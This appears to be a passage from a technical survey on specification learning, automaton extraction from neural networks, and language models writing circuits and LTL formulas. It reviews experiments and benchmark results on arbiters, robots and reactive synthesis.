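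With α = 4 and the same five demonstrations, removing unsafe traces after learning produced an automaton with 13 states and an average probability error of 0.00165. Enforcing safety during learning produced a much smaller automaton with an error of 0.00007. In tests with more demonstrations, enforcing safety during learning was also more accurate and produced more compact automata, but it was slower.

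The safety formula in this experiment forbids lava and, after contact with water, forbids charging until the robot has visited the drying tile or waited ten steps. This is nearly the whole rule that the learner was supposed to infer from the demonstrations. The result shows that the learner follows a rule it is given, but it is not evidence that the learner could have inferred the rule at this setting.

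### Robot cost against user preference

The synthesis step is again a game against the environment, which the robot wins by completing a trace that the learned automaton accepts. Each move adds to two totals, one for energy or distance and one for −log p, where p is the probability of the automaton's transition. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a low −log p total means that the user prefers this way of doing the task.

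The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. For every state, it keeps the pairs of worst-case costs that the robot can guarantee, and drops a pair if another is better on both costs. Suppose the environment can move to a state where the robot can guarantee (5, 5), or to one where it can guarantee (1, 10) or (10, 1). Before that move, the robot can guarantee only (5, 10) or (10, 5). The user picks a pair at the start, and the algorithm constructs the corresponding controller.

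In one test, the robot had to reach a charger without hitting a pedestrian. One strategy needed at most 47 units of energy and had a preference cost of 5.24, while another needed at most 12 units but had a preference cost of 15.39. In a test with moving fish, the robot completed the task within the predicted costs in all 1,000 simulated runs, in which the environment behaved randomly.

A real robot arm also used the method to learn to build an arch from nine demonstrations. One demonstration took three times as many actions as the fastest, and the robot chose the fastest way. In another test, it learned from three demonstrations to pour three liquors into a shaker while a person next to it sometimes borrowed a bottle. If the person took the bottle it needed, the robot poured from another one first or waited.

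For the cocktail, the safety rule was that liquor 2 must never come before liquors 0 and 1. Watanabe and colleagues write this as G(o2 → X(¬o0 ∧ ¬o1)), which forbids liquors 0 and 1 only at the step right after liquor 2. If a step without pouring can come between pours, the formula still allows the robot to pour liquor 2 first. The formula G(o2 → G(¬o0 ∧ ¬o1)) would rule this out.

The learned automata had only three to five states, and the environment determined the running time. The cocktail game took about eight minutes to solve. A game in which the robot had to catch one of two moving agents had 39,619 states and took 27 minutes.

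Reading frequencies as preferences causes problems if demonstrators had other reasons for their choices. If the fish had been in the way during the demonstrations, most people would have visited them first, and the learner would have recorded a preference for fish. Distance also affects the preference cost. In the paper's example automaton, each step through empty water has a probability of 0.8, so ten extra steps reduce a trace's probability by about 90%, even if the user does not care how long the robot takes.

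Mistakes in the demonstrations are a more serious problem. The proof of safety assumes that no demonstration breaks the safety formula, which a program can easily check in advance. But nothing checks whether each demonstration completes the task. If one of 1,000 traces ends before the robot reaches the shipwreck, merging states never removes that trace, so the automaton accepts stopping early as a rare way to finish the task. The preference cost discourages the robot from imitating it, but a user who chooses the strategy that uses the least energy may get a robot that always skips the shipwreck.

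## Explaining learned systems with formulas and automata, 2018 to 2026

A neural network trained to grant access to a shared bus has no written rules, but researchers can look for a formula or automaton that describes the traces it produces. The description may fit those traces, predict what the network will do in new runs, or reflect how the network decides.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Agreement with a log is evidence only that the description fits that log. To test whether it predicts other runs, researchers need runs that they did not use to find it. To test whether the description reflects how the network decides, they have to look inside the network, because two systems can behave identically but work differently.

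### Questions for a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after each step. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses such a network as the teacher for L\*, Angluin's algorithm for learning an automaton through queries. The network can classify any trace that L\* queries, but it cannot determine whether a proposed automaton classifies every trace correctly, so the method approximates that check.

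They divide the space of state vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. At first there is only one region. A program explores both automata in parallel, and two kinds of conflict can occur:

- The network and the proposed automaton classify a trace differently. L\* receives this trace as a counterexample.
- Two traces lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. Some continuation must then be acceptable after one trace and not after the other, according to the proposed automaton. The program tests both extended traces on the network. If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton on either, L\* receives a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the program splits it.

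The procedure ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, so the final automaton has no unnecessary states. However, the two automata can agree and still differ from the network.

Weiss and colleagues trained networks on randomly generated automata in 54 tests. The extraction procedure recovered the original automaton exactly in 36 tests, and in one it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. In one group of tests, where the original automata had ten states, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random traces on average, even for traces of 1,000 steps. This is good evidence that the extracted automata predict how the networks behave on new runs.

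Random traces are a weak test if nearly all of them are bad. Two other networks learned to recognise balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one. The automata from L\* handled parentheses nested only two or three deep when its counterexamples came from random sampling, but reached a depth of eight when they came from the search through regions. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that one of the networks accepted, although it had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training examples.

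Another network learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". L\* later produced an automaton with 134 states, whose classifications of the training examples were close to random. The method found mistakes in the network but could not explain its behaviour.

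The regions offer some evidence about how a network computes its output. If each region corresponds to one state of the automaton, the network may be storing that state in its memory. A stronger test would be to move the state vector into another region partway through a trace and check whether the network's later outputs match the automaton's from the corresponding state.

### Automata from transformers

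Transformers, the networks behind current language models, look back at the whole sequence instead of updating a state vector at each step. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that the automaton's states then correspond to the recurrent network's memory. They instead apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the numbers that the transformer computes just before its output. This produces Moore machines, automata whose states can have any label, not just "accept" or "reject".

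They trained small one-layer transformers on rules for sequences of 0s and 1s, using sequences of 32 steps, and tested them on sequences of 100 steps. They repeated the training with good examples only. The table shows accuracy on the last ten steps of the test sequences, averaged over three transformers:

| Rule | Training examples | Transformer follows the rule | Machine predicts the transformer | Machine equals the rule |
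|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | good and bad | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Only 1s | good only | 0% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | good and bad | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | good only | 42% | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s | good and bad | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

The correct automaton for "only 1s" enters a trap state at the first 0. Transformers trained only on good examples did not learn this state, because no sequence in their training data enters it. Without the trap, the extracted automaton has a single state and accepts everything. Gold identified the same problem for learners without bad examples. The extracted automaton is a good explanation here because it predicts the transformer's behavior perfectly and shows what is wrong with it.

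The results for "odd number of 1s" are more worrying. In two of three cases, the method returned exactly the intended machine, but on the last steps the machines predicted the transformers' behavior correctly only half the time, which is no better than guessing. The transformers followed the rule for about the first 17 steps on average and then failed. An engineer who saw only the extracted machine would wrongly conclude that the transformer had learned the rule.

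These experiments used two symbols, whereas a language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents a method for recurrent networks with very large or infinite sets of inputs. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) show how to construct a weighted automaton from a one-layer transformer of the type used in language models. A weighted automaton computes a value for a sequence by multiplying the weights along each path for that sequence and adding the products.

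The construction uses a table like the one in L\*, but each entry is the transformer's numerical output instead of "yes" or "no". If the infinite table of all beginnings and continuations has rank d, a weighted automaton with d states can reproduce the outputs exactly. Otherwise, the method keeps the r most important components of a finite table and builds an approximate automaton with r states.

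The finite table needs a row for every sequence up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, sequences of at most two tokens require 2.5 billion rows. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model and a weighted automaton give outputs nearly the same probabilities. The test needs only samples, so it works for models whose internal parameters are secret. It can support claims about typical outputs, but if it allows a total difference of 1%, it could miss a dangerous output that occurs once in a thousand samples.

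### Automata from an agent's runs

In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) describe the behaviour of language-model agents. (Their tool is unrelated to the LTL learner of the same name.) They recorded 20 runs of a security-testing agent on each of 12 tasks. A language model sorted the agent's actions and the responses into categories, such as "looked up user information". A state-merging algorithm turned the sequences of categories into a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition.

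In the chain for one task, the agent finished immediately in 30% of cases after finding what it needed, and otherwise kept exploring. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that they do not know exactly why it takes one of these unnecessary steps. The chain summarises the recorded runs, and its probabilities are rough estimates for new ones. For example, if something happens in 6 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%.

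They also used the chains to give hints to a smaller language model. Without hints, the model succeeded in 3 of 60 runs. With the best of four hinting methods, it succeeded in 17, and with the other three, in between 1 and 5. The chains therefore contain useful information about the tasks, but this result is not evidence that they reflect how the original agent decides.

### What distinguishes two sets of runs

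A formula can also explain how two systems differ. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (2019) defines a contrastive explanation as a formula that is true of one set of traces and false of the other. Neider and Gavran's formula for the leader election was an explanation of this kind, but their exact method fails if noise in the traces prevents any formula from fitting perfectly. BayesLTL, the model in the Bayesian paper, looks for several formulas that fit perfectly or almost perfectly.

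BayesLTL chooses one of a few templates, such as "p eventually happens" or "q follows every p", and joins several copies of it with "and". Its prior favors fewer copies, and the user can give more weight to certain templates or propositions. There are too many candidates to try them all, since ten propositions can fill a template's two blanks in 100 ways, which gives 2^100 possible combinations.

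Accuracy is the share of traces that the formula puts in the correct set. Even a perfect score shows only that the formula fits these traces. Suppose we compare the arbiter that alternates grants with the one that grants only on request, and client 1 never makes a request in the logs. F g1 is true of every log from the alternating arbiter and false of every log from the other. But once client 1 makes a request, both arbiters give it a grant, and the formula no longer separates them.

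*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) searches for probabilistic formulas that distinguish desirable reinforcement learning strategies from undesirable ones, using model checkers to guide the search. *A Framework for understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* groups an agent's traces from the computer game StarCraft II by action patterns, then looks for formulas that describe each group.

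### A formula for a policy

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that formulas learned from two sets of traces depend heavily on how the traces were generated. They assume access to the policy itself, which gives the probability of each action in each state. They search for a formula of the form F φ ∧ G ψ, where φ is the agent's goal and ψ is a condition it maintains throughout.

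For each candidate formula, the method trains a new policy to satisfy it, then compares the new policy's action probabilities with the original's in sampled states, using a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical. If the original policy turns left or right with equal probability, a new policy that turns left 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.02, and one that turns left 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.51. The search moves to a similar formula if its policy is a better match, and stops when no similar formula is better. The method runs the search from several starting formulas because it can stop at one that is better than all similar formulas but not the best overall.

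This comparison can rule out formulas that are too permissive. A policy trained only to reach a flag may go straight past a defender, while the original policy strongly favors actions that avoid it. The formula "eventually reach the flag" would then fit every run of the original policy but predict its actions badly.

Yuasa and colleagues tested the method on capture the flag, car parking and robot navigation. They trained the original policies on known formulas, and the search recovered the objectives. These tests favoured the method because each policy had an objective that the method could express. If a policy has no such objective, the search still returns whichever formula matches best. The method supports claims about what the policy will do in states like the sampled ones, but it does not show that the policy represents the formula internally, since a policy can produce the same probabilities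 in another way.

### Reasons within a single run

A formula can also help explain what went wrong in one run. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of observations that guarantees the result even if all the others change. A contrastive explanation is a set of observations that would reverse the result if they changed.

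Suppose an arbiter raises both grants at step 1 and again at step 3, which violates mutual exclusion twice. Either pair of grants is enough to guarantee a violation, so each pair is an abductive explanation. Removing the violation requires changing one grant from each pair, so there are four smallest contrastive explanations. Each is a hitting set because it contains at least one observation from every abductive explanation.

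*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) defines similar explanations for reactive systems and gives more general, symbolic versions of them. In the arbiter example, these explanations show which grants broke the rule, but not why the arbiter raised them.

### Adding requirements one at a time

Synthesised controllers can also be hard to understand, even though they come from a written specification. Kress-Gazit and Torfah report that developers still prefer to write code by hand, partly because the output of synthesis tools is mostly unreadable. In *Explainable Reactive Synthesis* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Torfah build the controller in stages. Their tool starts with a few requirements and a controller that satisfies them. When the user adds a requirement, the tool finds the fewest changes that repair the controller and justifies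 them with counterexamples. A change can give a state a different output or redirect a transition.

Their example starts with the arbiter that alternates between the clients, which satisfies mutual exclusion and response. The user then requires that a client get a grant only if it has made a request. The tool makes five repairs:

| Counterexample | Repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody makes a request, but client 1 gets a grant | The start state no longer gives a grant |
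| Nobody makes a request, but client 2 gets a grant | Without requests, the arbiter stays in the start state |
| Client 1 keeps making requests, but only client 2 gets grants | If only client 1 makes a request, the start state leads to a new state |
| Both clients make requests at once, but only client 2 gets grants | If both make requests, the start state leads to another new state |
| The clients take turns making requests, but client 1 never gets a grant | If client 1 makes a request while client 2 has the bus, the arbiter goes to the second new state |

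The first repair removes an unwanted grant but leaves client 1 without any grants, so the third, fourth and fifth repairs are needed to restore response.

Because a constraint solver finds the repairs and a model checker finds the counterexamples, the explanation is exactly right about the controller's behaviour, even in runs nobody has recorded. But it does not explain why the solver returned this controller rather than another that needed equally few changes, and other counterexamples could have justified the same repairs.

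The explanations also get long. Extending the full arbiter from two clients to three required 19 changes, each with its own counterexample, for a controller with eight states. This took 288 seconds, while a standard tool synthesised the three-client arbiter directly in 26 seconds.

### Reading the formulas

A formula that accurately describes a system may still be of little use to people who misread it. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. No paper had tested this claim on anyone other than its own authors.

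Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid, and an STL specification for the blue team. To win, blue had to avoid the stationary red agents and bring a flag back to its home region. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lost. After an introduction with practice questions, each participant answered 30 questions drawn at random from 60 and was paid extra for correct answers.

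The specifications came in three formats:

- **Formula:** the STL formula in its usual notation.
- **Text:** an English translation of the symbols, with each basic condition on its own line and indentation to show which conditions belonged together.
- **Tree:** a decision tree with the basic conditions as its nodes.

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would score about 50%.

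Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped after finding one winning plan. This is a serious problem for safety, because people check specifications to find the bad behaviour they allow.

People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). They were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred the text format, but format made no significant difference to accuracy. Neither did the number of symbols (17 to 49) or the depth of nesting.

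The English text did not help participants, so unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain their difficulty. The task required them to consider every possible plan, which is much harder than understanding what a formula means and closer to what an engineer has to do before trusting a specification. The experiment did not compare formulas with other kinds of explanation, such as example runs, so it does not show whether those would work better.

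Greenman, Saarinen, Nelson and Krishnamurthi studied an easier task in *Little Tricky Logic*. Students in a logic course and researchers who already knew LTL translated between English and LTL and judged whether single traces satisfied a formula. According to Siu and colleagues, the participants often misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes overlooked "eventually" or "always" or added them by accident. They made many mistakes translating English into LTL, but tended to do well translating LTL into English.

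Such mistakes matter because an LTL learner can return r1 → F g1 instead of the response rule G(r1 → F g1), and a reader who overlooks the G would miss the difference.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements about single traces and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, perhaps because there were only two possible answers and the participants had training. But these participants also found it harder to recognise that a trace violated a formula than that it satisfied one. Earlier studies of Z, another specification language, found similar problems. In one, students in a specification course identified 89% of symbols correctly but interpreted only 63% of incomplete operations correctly.

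Siu and colleagues recommend training people to look for ways a specification can fail, as auditors do. They also suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, and showing example runs next to each formula. The counterexamples of Baumeister and colleagues are such runs, and they show the failures that participants tended to miss. A model checker could also search for a losing plan automatically, but someone would again have to write and check a formal definition of winning.

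## Language models that write circuits and specifications, 2021 to 2026

Synthesis tools find a controller by solving a game or a set of constraints. In *Neural Circuit Synthesis from Specification Patterns*, Schmitt, Hahn and colleagues (2021) instead trained a transformer to read an LTL specification and write a circuit, gate by gate, in the text format of the synthesis competition. The circuit isn't guaranteed to be correct, so a model checker checks it against the specification.

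A transformer can be useful here even if its guesses are unreliable, because checking a circuit is much easier than finding one. Checking is in PSPACE, while synthesis can take doubly exponential time. The model checker rejects wrong circuits, so a wrong guess wastes some time but never leads to a wrong answer. If the specification is unrealizable, the transformer instead writes a circuit for the environment's winning strategy, and the model checker tests whether it defeats every controller. But if every guess fails, the method doesn't determine whether the specification is realizable, whereas a symbolic tool eventually would.

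The competition's 346 problems were too few to train on, and an attempt to do so failed. Schmitt and colleagues therefore took the problems apart into 2,099 assumptions and guarantees and recombined these at random. They added guarantees until a specification became unrealizable, then assumptions until it became realizable again, and so on. Strix, a symbolic tool, solved the results, which gave 200,000 training examples. The table shows how often at least one guess was correct:

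| Problems | 1 guess | 16 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| New random combinations | 53.1% | 78.7% |
| Small competition problems | 51.7% | 67.6% |
| Combinations that Strix could not solve in two minutes | 12.6% | 31.1% |
| Small smart-home problems | 19.0% | 47.6% |

With four guesses, the transformer solved 69.5% of the random combinations. It would have solved 95% if each guess had an independent 53% chance of success, but it tended to fail repeatedly on the same problems. The smart-home problems are the best test of whether it can handle new kinds of specification, since the training data contained no pieces of them. It solved only 11.1% of the full smart-home set, which includes larger specifications.

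Many of the correct circuits differed from the ones Strix had found. For the arbiter with two clients, the transformer wrote the alternating circuit that ignores requests, and the model checker accepted it.

In *Iterative Circuit Repair Against Formal Specifications*, Cosler, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) trained another transformer to repair incorrect circuits. It reads the specification and the faulty circuit and writes a new circuit. In one example, an arbiter for four clients used the same wire for two of the grants, so both clients got the bus at once. Two grants still shared a wire after the first repair, but the second repair produced a correct arbiter. Repairs raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points on new random combinations and by 11.8 on competition problems.

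*NeuroSynt* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) ran a guesser and a symbolic tool in parallel, so the symbolic tool could still settle problems on which every guess failed. With Strix as the symbolic tool, the combination solved 31 more of the 2022 competition problems than Strix alone. The guesser also solved 20 problems that no tool in the competition had solved. But its training data contained pieces of the competition problems, so it might do worse on unfamiliar specifications.

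### Two studies with opposite results

In 2026 two groups tested general-purpose language models on problems from the 2025 competition. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) used 433 problems labelled realizable and allowed ten minutes for each. The symbolic tool ltlsynt solved 396 of them, in an average of 4.6 seconds.

GPT-5 had one try per problem, with medium reasoning and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. It solved 150 problems when it had to write individual gates and 229 when it could write in SMV, the model checker's more readable input language. Qwen, a smaller open model, could retry until time ran out but got no feedback on its earlier mistakes, and it solved at most 50.

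Of GPT-5's 204 failures in SMV, 72 came from running out of tokens and 51 from syntax errors. The model checker ran out of time on another 41 circuits and proved only 40 wrong. A machine that gets stuck satisfies every LTL formula because it has no infinite traces, so Egolf and colleagues set the checker to reject such machines.

Two months later, Frederik Schmitt, Matthias Cosler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Natural Synthesis*. They used all 1,586 problems, including unrealizable ones, and removed names and comments that might give away the answer. Their models wrote Verilog, a hardware language in which one line can describe an operation on many signals. If a circuit violated the specification, the model checker produced a counterexample, and the model received it with an instruction to repair the circuit. The table shows how many problems each model solved:

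| Model | First try | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

The competition's winner, ltlsynt, had solved 1,297. GPT-5.5 beat this score on its first try, while Gemini was behind until it received counterexamples.

Both models used their highest reasoning setting. Reasoning tokens are the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Without them, GPT-5.5 solved 123 problems on the first try. It solved 911 with about 1,000 reasoning tokens per problem, 1,287 with about 3,500 and 1,392 with about 6,900, so additional tokens helped less and less.

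GPT-5 succeeded on 229 of the 433 problems Egolf and colleagues ran it on, or 53%. Their results table lists its score as 229 of 1,586, or 14%, because the total includes problems they didn't run it on.

Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their use of unrealizable specifications, Verilog, counterexamples and larger reasoning budgets. GPT-5.5 was ahead before it received any counterexamples, so they cannot explain its lead. A larger budget does not fully explain it either. At its medium setting, GPT-5.5 almost matched ltlsynt's competition score with about 3,500 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-5 had written about 8,900 output tokens per problem in SMV.

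The newer model and the output language probably account for much of the difference. The language matters, since GPT-5 solved one and a half times as many problems in SMV as with gates. But neither group tested GPT-5 with Verilog or GPT-5.5 with SMV, so the two effects cannot be separated.

The first study's choice of problems also favoured ltlsynt. In that study, ltlsynt solved 91% of the 433 realizable problems in ten minutes each, but it solved only 82% of the full set in the competition, where it had an hour.

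### Same problems, different resources

The competition gave each symbolic tool 60 minutes and 160 GB of memory per problem. GPT-5.5 took about four minutes to answer a difficult problem, but on far more powerful hardware. A model checker then tested its circuits, with a ten-minute limit and 32 GB of memory.

Egolf and colleagues argue that a fair test would give every tool the same computing power multiplied by time. OpenAI does not disclose its hardware, so they instead gave every tool the same time and limited GPT-5 to one try as rough compensation. Faster hardware might not have helped ltlsynt much, since every problem it solved within the ten-minute limit took it about five minutes at most.

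The symbolic tools have also improved since the 2025 competition. With half an hour for each problem, SemML 2.0 decided realizability for 1,412 of these problems and produced circuits for 1,375. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on its first try, with 1,392. After two repairs it is still ahead, solving 55 more problems than SemML 2.0 decided and 92 more than SemML 2.0 produced circuits for. This probably understates what GPT-5.5 can do, because the model checker may have failed to finish checking some correct circuits.

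The competition's problems are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. GPT-5.5's poor score without reasoning tokens suggests it was not simply recalling solutions, although training on similar specifications may have helped.

Egolf and colleagues recommend running symbolic tools and language models in parallel, as NeuroSynt does. In their own LTL tests, this would have solved only five more problems than the 396 that ltlsynt solved alone. The benefit should be larger with GPT-5.5, which must have solved at least 170 problems that ltlsynt did not, since its total was 170 higher.

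### Circuits for any number of clients

An arbiter built for 27 clients cannot serve 28, so parameterised synthesis aims to find one template that works for every number of clients n. The arbiter's rules become G(ri → F gi) for every client i, and G ¬(gi ∧ gj) for every two different clients i and j.

*Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) studies networks in which each client has its own process. The processes are copies of one machine, form a ring, and communicate only by passing a token to their neighbour. Jacobs and Bloem proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some machine satisfies a given specification in such a network. For any computer program, they can write a specification that forces each process to output every step of the program's run until the program halts. A machine that satisfies this specification exists exactly if the program halts, which no algorithm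 can decide for every program.

Checking a proposed machine in a few small rings can be enough to verify it for rings of all sizes. Jacobs and Bloem use a theorem by Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi, which applies if the rules do not use X and every process keeps passing the token on. A rule about single clients, such as response, then holds in every ring if it holds in rings of up to two processes. For a rule about any two clients, such as mutual exclusion, rings of up to four are enough.

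Other symbolic methods make the search itself easier. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes a method that starts from a sketch of a distributed algorithm and only fills in thresholds, which can depend on the number of processes.

*Natural Synthesis* turned competition problems into 57 specifications with a parameter n. It asked the models for Verilog modules that work for any n, then checked each module at different sizes, up to the largest in the competition. On average over three runs, about 35 modules from Gemini and 36 from GPT-5.5 passed. Counterexamples raised Gemini's average to 38 but did not help GPT-5.5. When the modules had to work only at the largest size, Gemini solved 38 problems and GPT-5.5 solved 41, while each of the two symbolic tools solved 19.

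A module that passes at every tested size may still fail at a larger one. Suppose an arbiter grants the bus to each client in turn and stores the current client's number in five bits, which can represent 0 to 31. It works for up to 32 clients, so it would pass every test up to 27. With 33 clients, the counter returns to 0 after 31, and the last client never gets a grant. A test with 33 clients would catch this mistake, but an arbiter with a six-bit counter would pass that test and first fail at 65 clients.

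The theorem about small rings does not apply here because each process in a ring is a machine that does not depend on n, while a Verilog module is a single circuit that can use n in any calculation. An engineer who will never need more than 27 clients can still rely on the module after checking every size up to 27.

### From English to formulas

A synthesis tool needs a specification, and writing one takes training in logic. In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates English sentences into LTL, using a prompt with two worked examples. For *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) instead trained models on 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. They hid the specific facts in each sentence so that the models would learn logical structure that applies in any field.

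Besides the formula, nl2spec produces sub-translations, which match phrases in the sentence to parts of the formula. In one example, it translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b), which wrongly requires a and b to be true at every step. A user can correct the sub-translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b", and the model then produces G(a → b). The tool also queries the model several times and shows how often each translation came up.

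To test nl2spec, five experts wrote 36 sentences they expected to be difficult, together with the formulas they had in mind. Using Codex, a model from 2022, nl2spec translated 16 (44%) correctly on its own. Up to three rounds of edits to the sub-translations fixed another 15, for a total of 31 (86%). The researchers made these edits and could compare the results with the experts' formulas, so a user who does not know LTL would probably do worse.

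At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous. One was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b at the same step as a or at the next one. The tool returned G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. Other readers might think b must hold at both of the next two steps. A better model could flag the ambiguity, but it could not determine the expert's meaning from the sentence alone.

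In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six later models on 15 requirements from real software projects, with five tries for each. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. These scores are not directly comparable with the 44% for Codex, because Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula they judged to match the requirement, while the earlier test accepted only formulas with the meaning the expert intended.

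Long requirements were sometimes easier than short ones. Every model succeeded every time on a long requirement that described repeated attempts to connect until one of several things happened, because its phrases correspond closely to LTL operators. A short requirement said that only the user who started a call may talk and that others may only listen. The models often left out one of these two conditions, and only 27% of their formulas were correct.

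### A correct circuit for the wrong rule

The lowest score, 17%, was for a requirement that allows operators to override an automatic setting manually, except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini translated it as

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that the automatic setting is active, e and h stand for the two conditions, and p means that manual override is permitted. The formula requires permission when neither condition holds, but it never forbids permission when one of them does. The missing part is G((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

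A controller that always permits manual override satisfies GPT-5 mini's formula, so a synthesis tool could return it and a model checker would accept it. The checker can compare the circuit with the formula because both have exact meanings, but it cannot detect a mistake in translating the English requirement into the formula.

Translating the requirement several times and choosing the most common answer would not have helped either, because four of the six models mistranslated it in all five tries.

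The researchers behind *Natural Synthesis* could measure translation errors because they started with formal specifications. They described the 57 specifications in English, set each parameter to its largest value and had Gemini translate the descriptions back into formal specifications. A program then compared each translation with the original. These are the averages over three runs:

| Result | Translations |
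|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the original | 9.3 |
| Proved not equivalent | 8.7 |
| Still malformed after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Undecided after 30 minutes | 26.3 |

About half of the translations that the program could decide were equivalent to the original. The proportion may differ among the undecided ones, which are probably more complex. The descriptions may also have been clearer than ordinary requirements, since their writers could see the formulas.

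A translation that is not equivalent to the original can still be safe to use if it is stricter, because every circuit that satisfies it also satisfies the original. If it is more permissive, a circuit can pass the check and still break the intended rule.

When Gemini translated the English into formulas and then wrote circuits from those formulas, 30 of 57 circuits satisfied the original specification. About 32 did when it wrote Verilog directly from the English, and about 38 did when it started from the original formulas. However, engineers who skip the translation have no formula to inspect or to check the circuit against.

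Engineers on a real project have no original formula, so they can check a circuit only against the translation. On average, 33.7 circuits per run passed that check, but only 25.7 of them also passed the check against the original. Engineers would therefore have accepted about eight unconfirmed circuits per run. Some of these may still have been correct, since the model checker sometimes ran out of time.

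## From example traces to a working controller, 2023 to 2026

A designer who dislikes the arbiter that alternates grants may find it hard to write the missing rule in logic. The website of the synthesis tool Strix offers three extra formulas to prevent unrequested grants, but according to *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints*, with these formulas Strix produces a nine-state controller that is more complicated than the task needs. Writing down a short run of a good arbiter is easier, because the designer chooses both the requests and the grants and can ignore all other request sequences. The paper's method takes the core rules and a few such runs and constructs a controller that satisfies the rules and reproduces the runs.

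*Synthesizing Finite-state Protocols from Scenarios and Requirements* (Alur, Martin and colleagues, 2014) is a forerunner of this idea. It builds incomplete state machines from sample runs of a protocol, then completes them to meet safety and liveness requirements. The sample runs must cover every state of the finished protocol, and there is no adversarial environment.

### Two runs of the arbiter

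Suppose the rules are mutual exclusion and the two response rules, and the designer adds these two runs:

| Run | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | no request, no grant | r1, g1 | r2, g2 |
| Second | r1 and r2, g1 | no request, g2 | |

The first step of the first run rules out the alternating arbiter, which grants the bus at every step, but not a controller that waits one step and then alternates. If the designer just added the runs to the specification as formulas, an ordinary synthesis tool could still return a controller that follows the runs and then ignores all requests, so the method generalises the runs first.

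It arranges them in a tree, which has six states here, and tries to merge each state with earlier ones, as RPNI does. It keeps a merge only if the same input never requires two different outputs and if the partial machine can still be completed into a controller that satisfies the rules.

The first merge joins the start state with the state after the idle step, so the arbiter gives no grant while nobody makes a request. The method then tries to merge the start state with the state in which both clients have made requests and only client 1 has received a grant. The rules block this merge because, if both clients made requests at every step, the merged machine would grant the bus to client 1 forever. The remaining three states can merge with the start state.

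This leaves a partial machine with two states. For each missing transition, the method picks an output and a next state, and it adds a new state only if no existing one works. The arbiter needs one more state, for when client 1 is waiting. In the table, the entries in italics are the ones that the examples did not supply, and the arbiter returns to "nobody waiting" unless the entry names a waiting client:

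| State | No request | r1 only | r2 only | r1 and r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waiting | no grant | g1 | g2 | g1, client 2 waits |
| Client 2 waiting | g2 | *g2, client 1 waits* | *g2* | *g2, client 1 waits* |
| Client 1 waiting | *g1* | *g1* | *g1, client 2 waits* | *g1, client 2 waits* |

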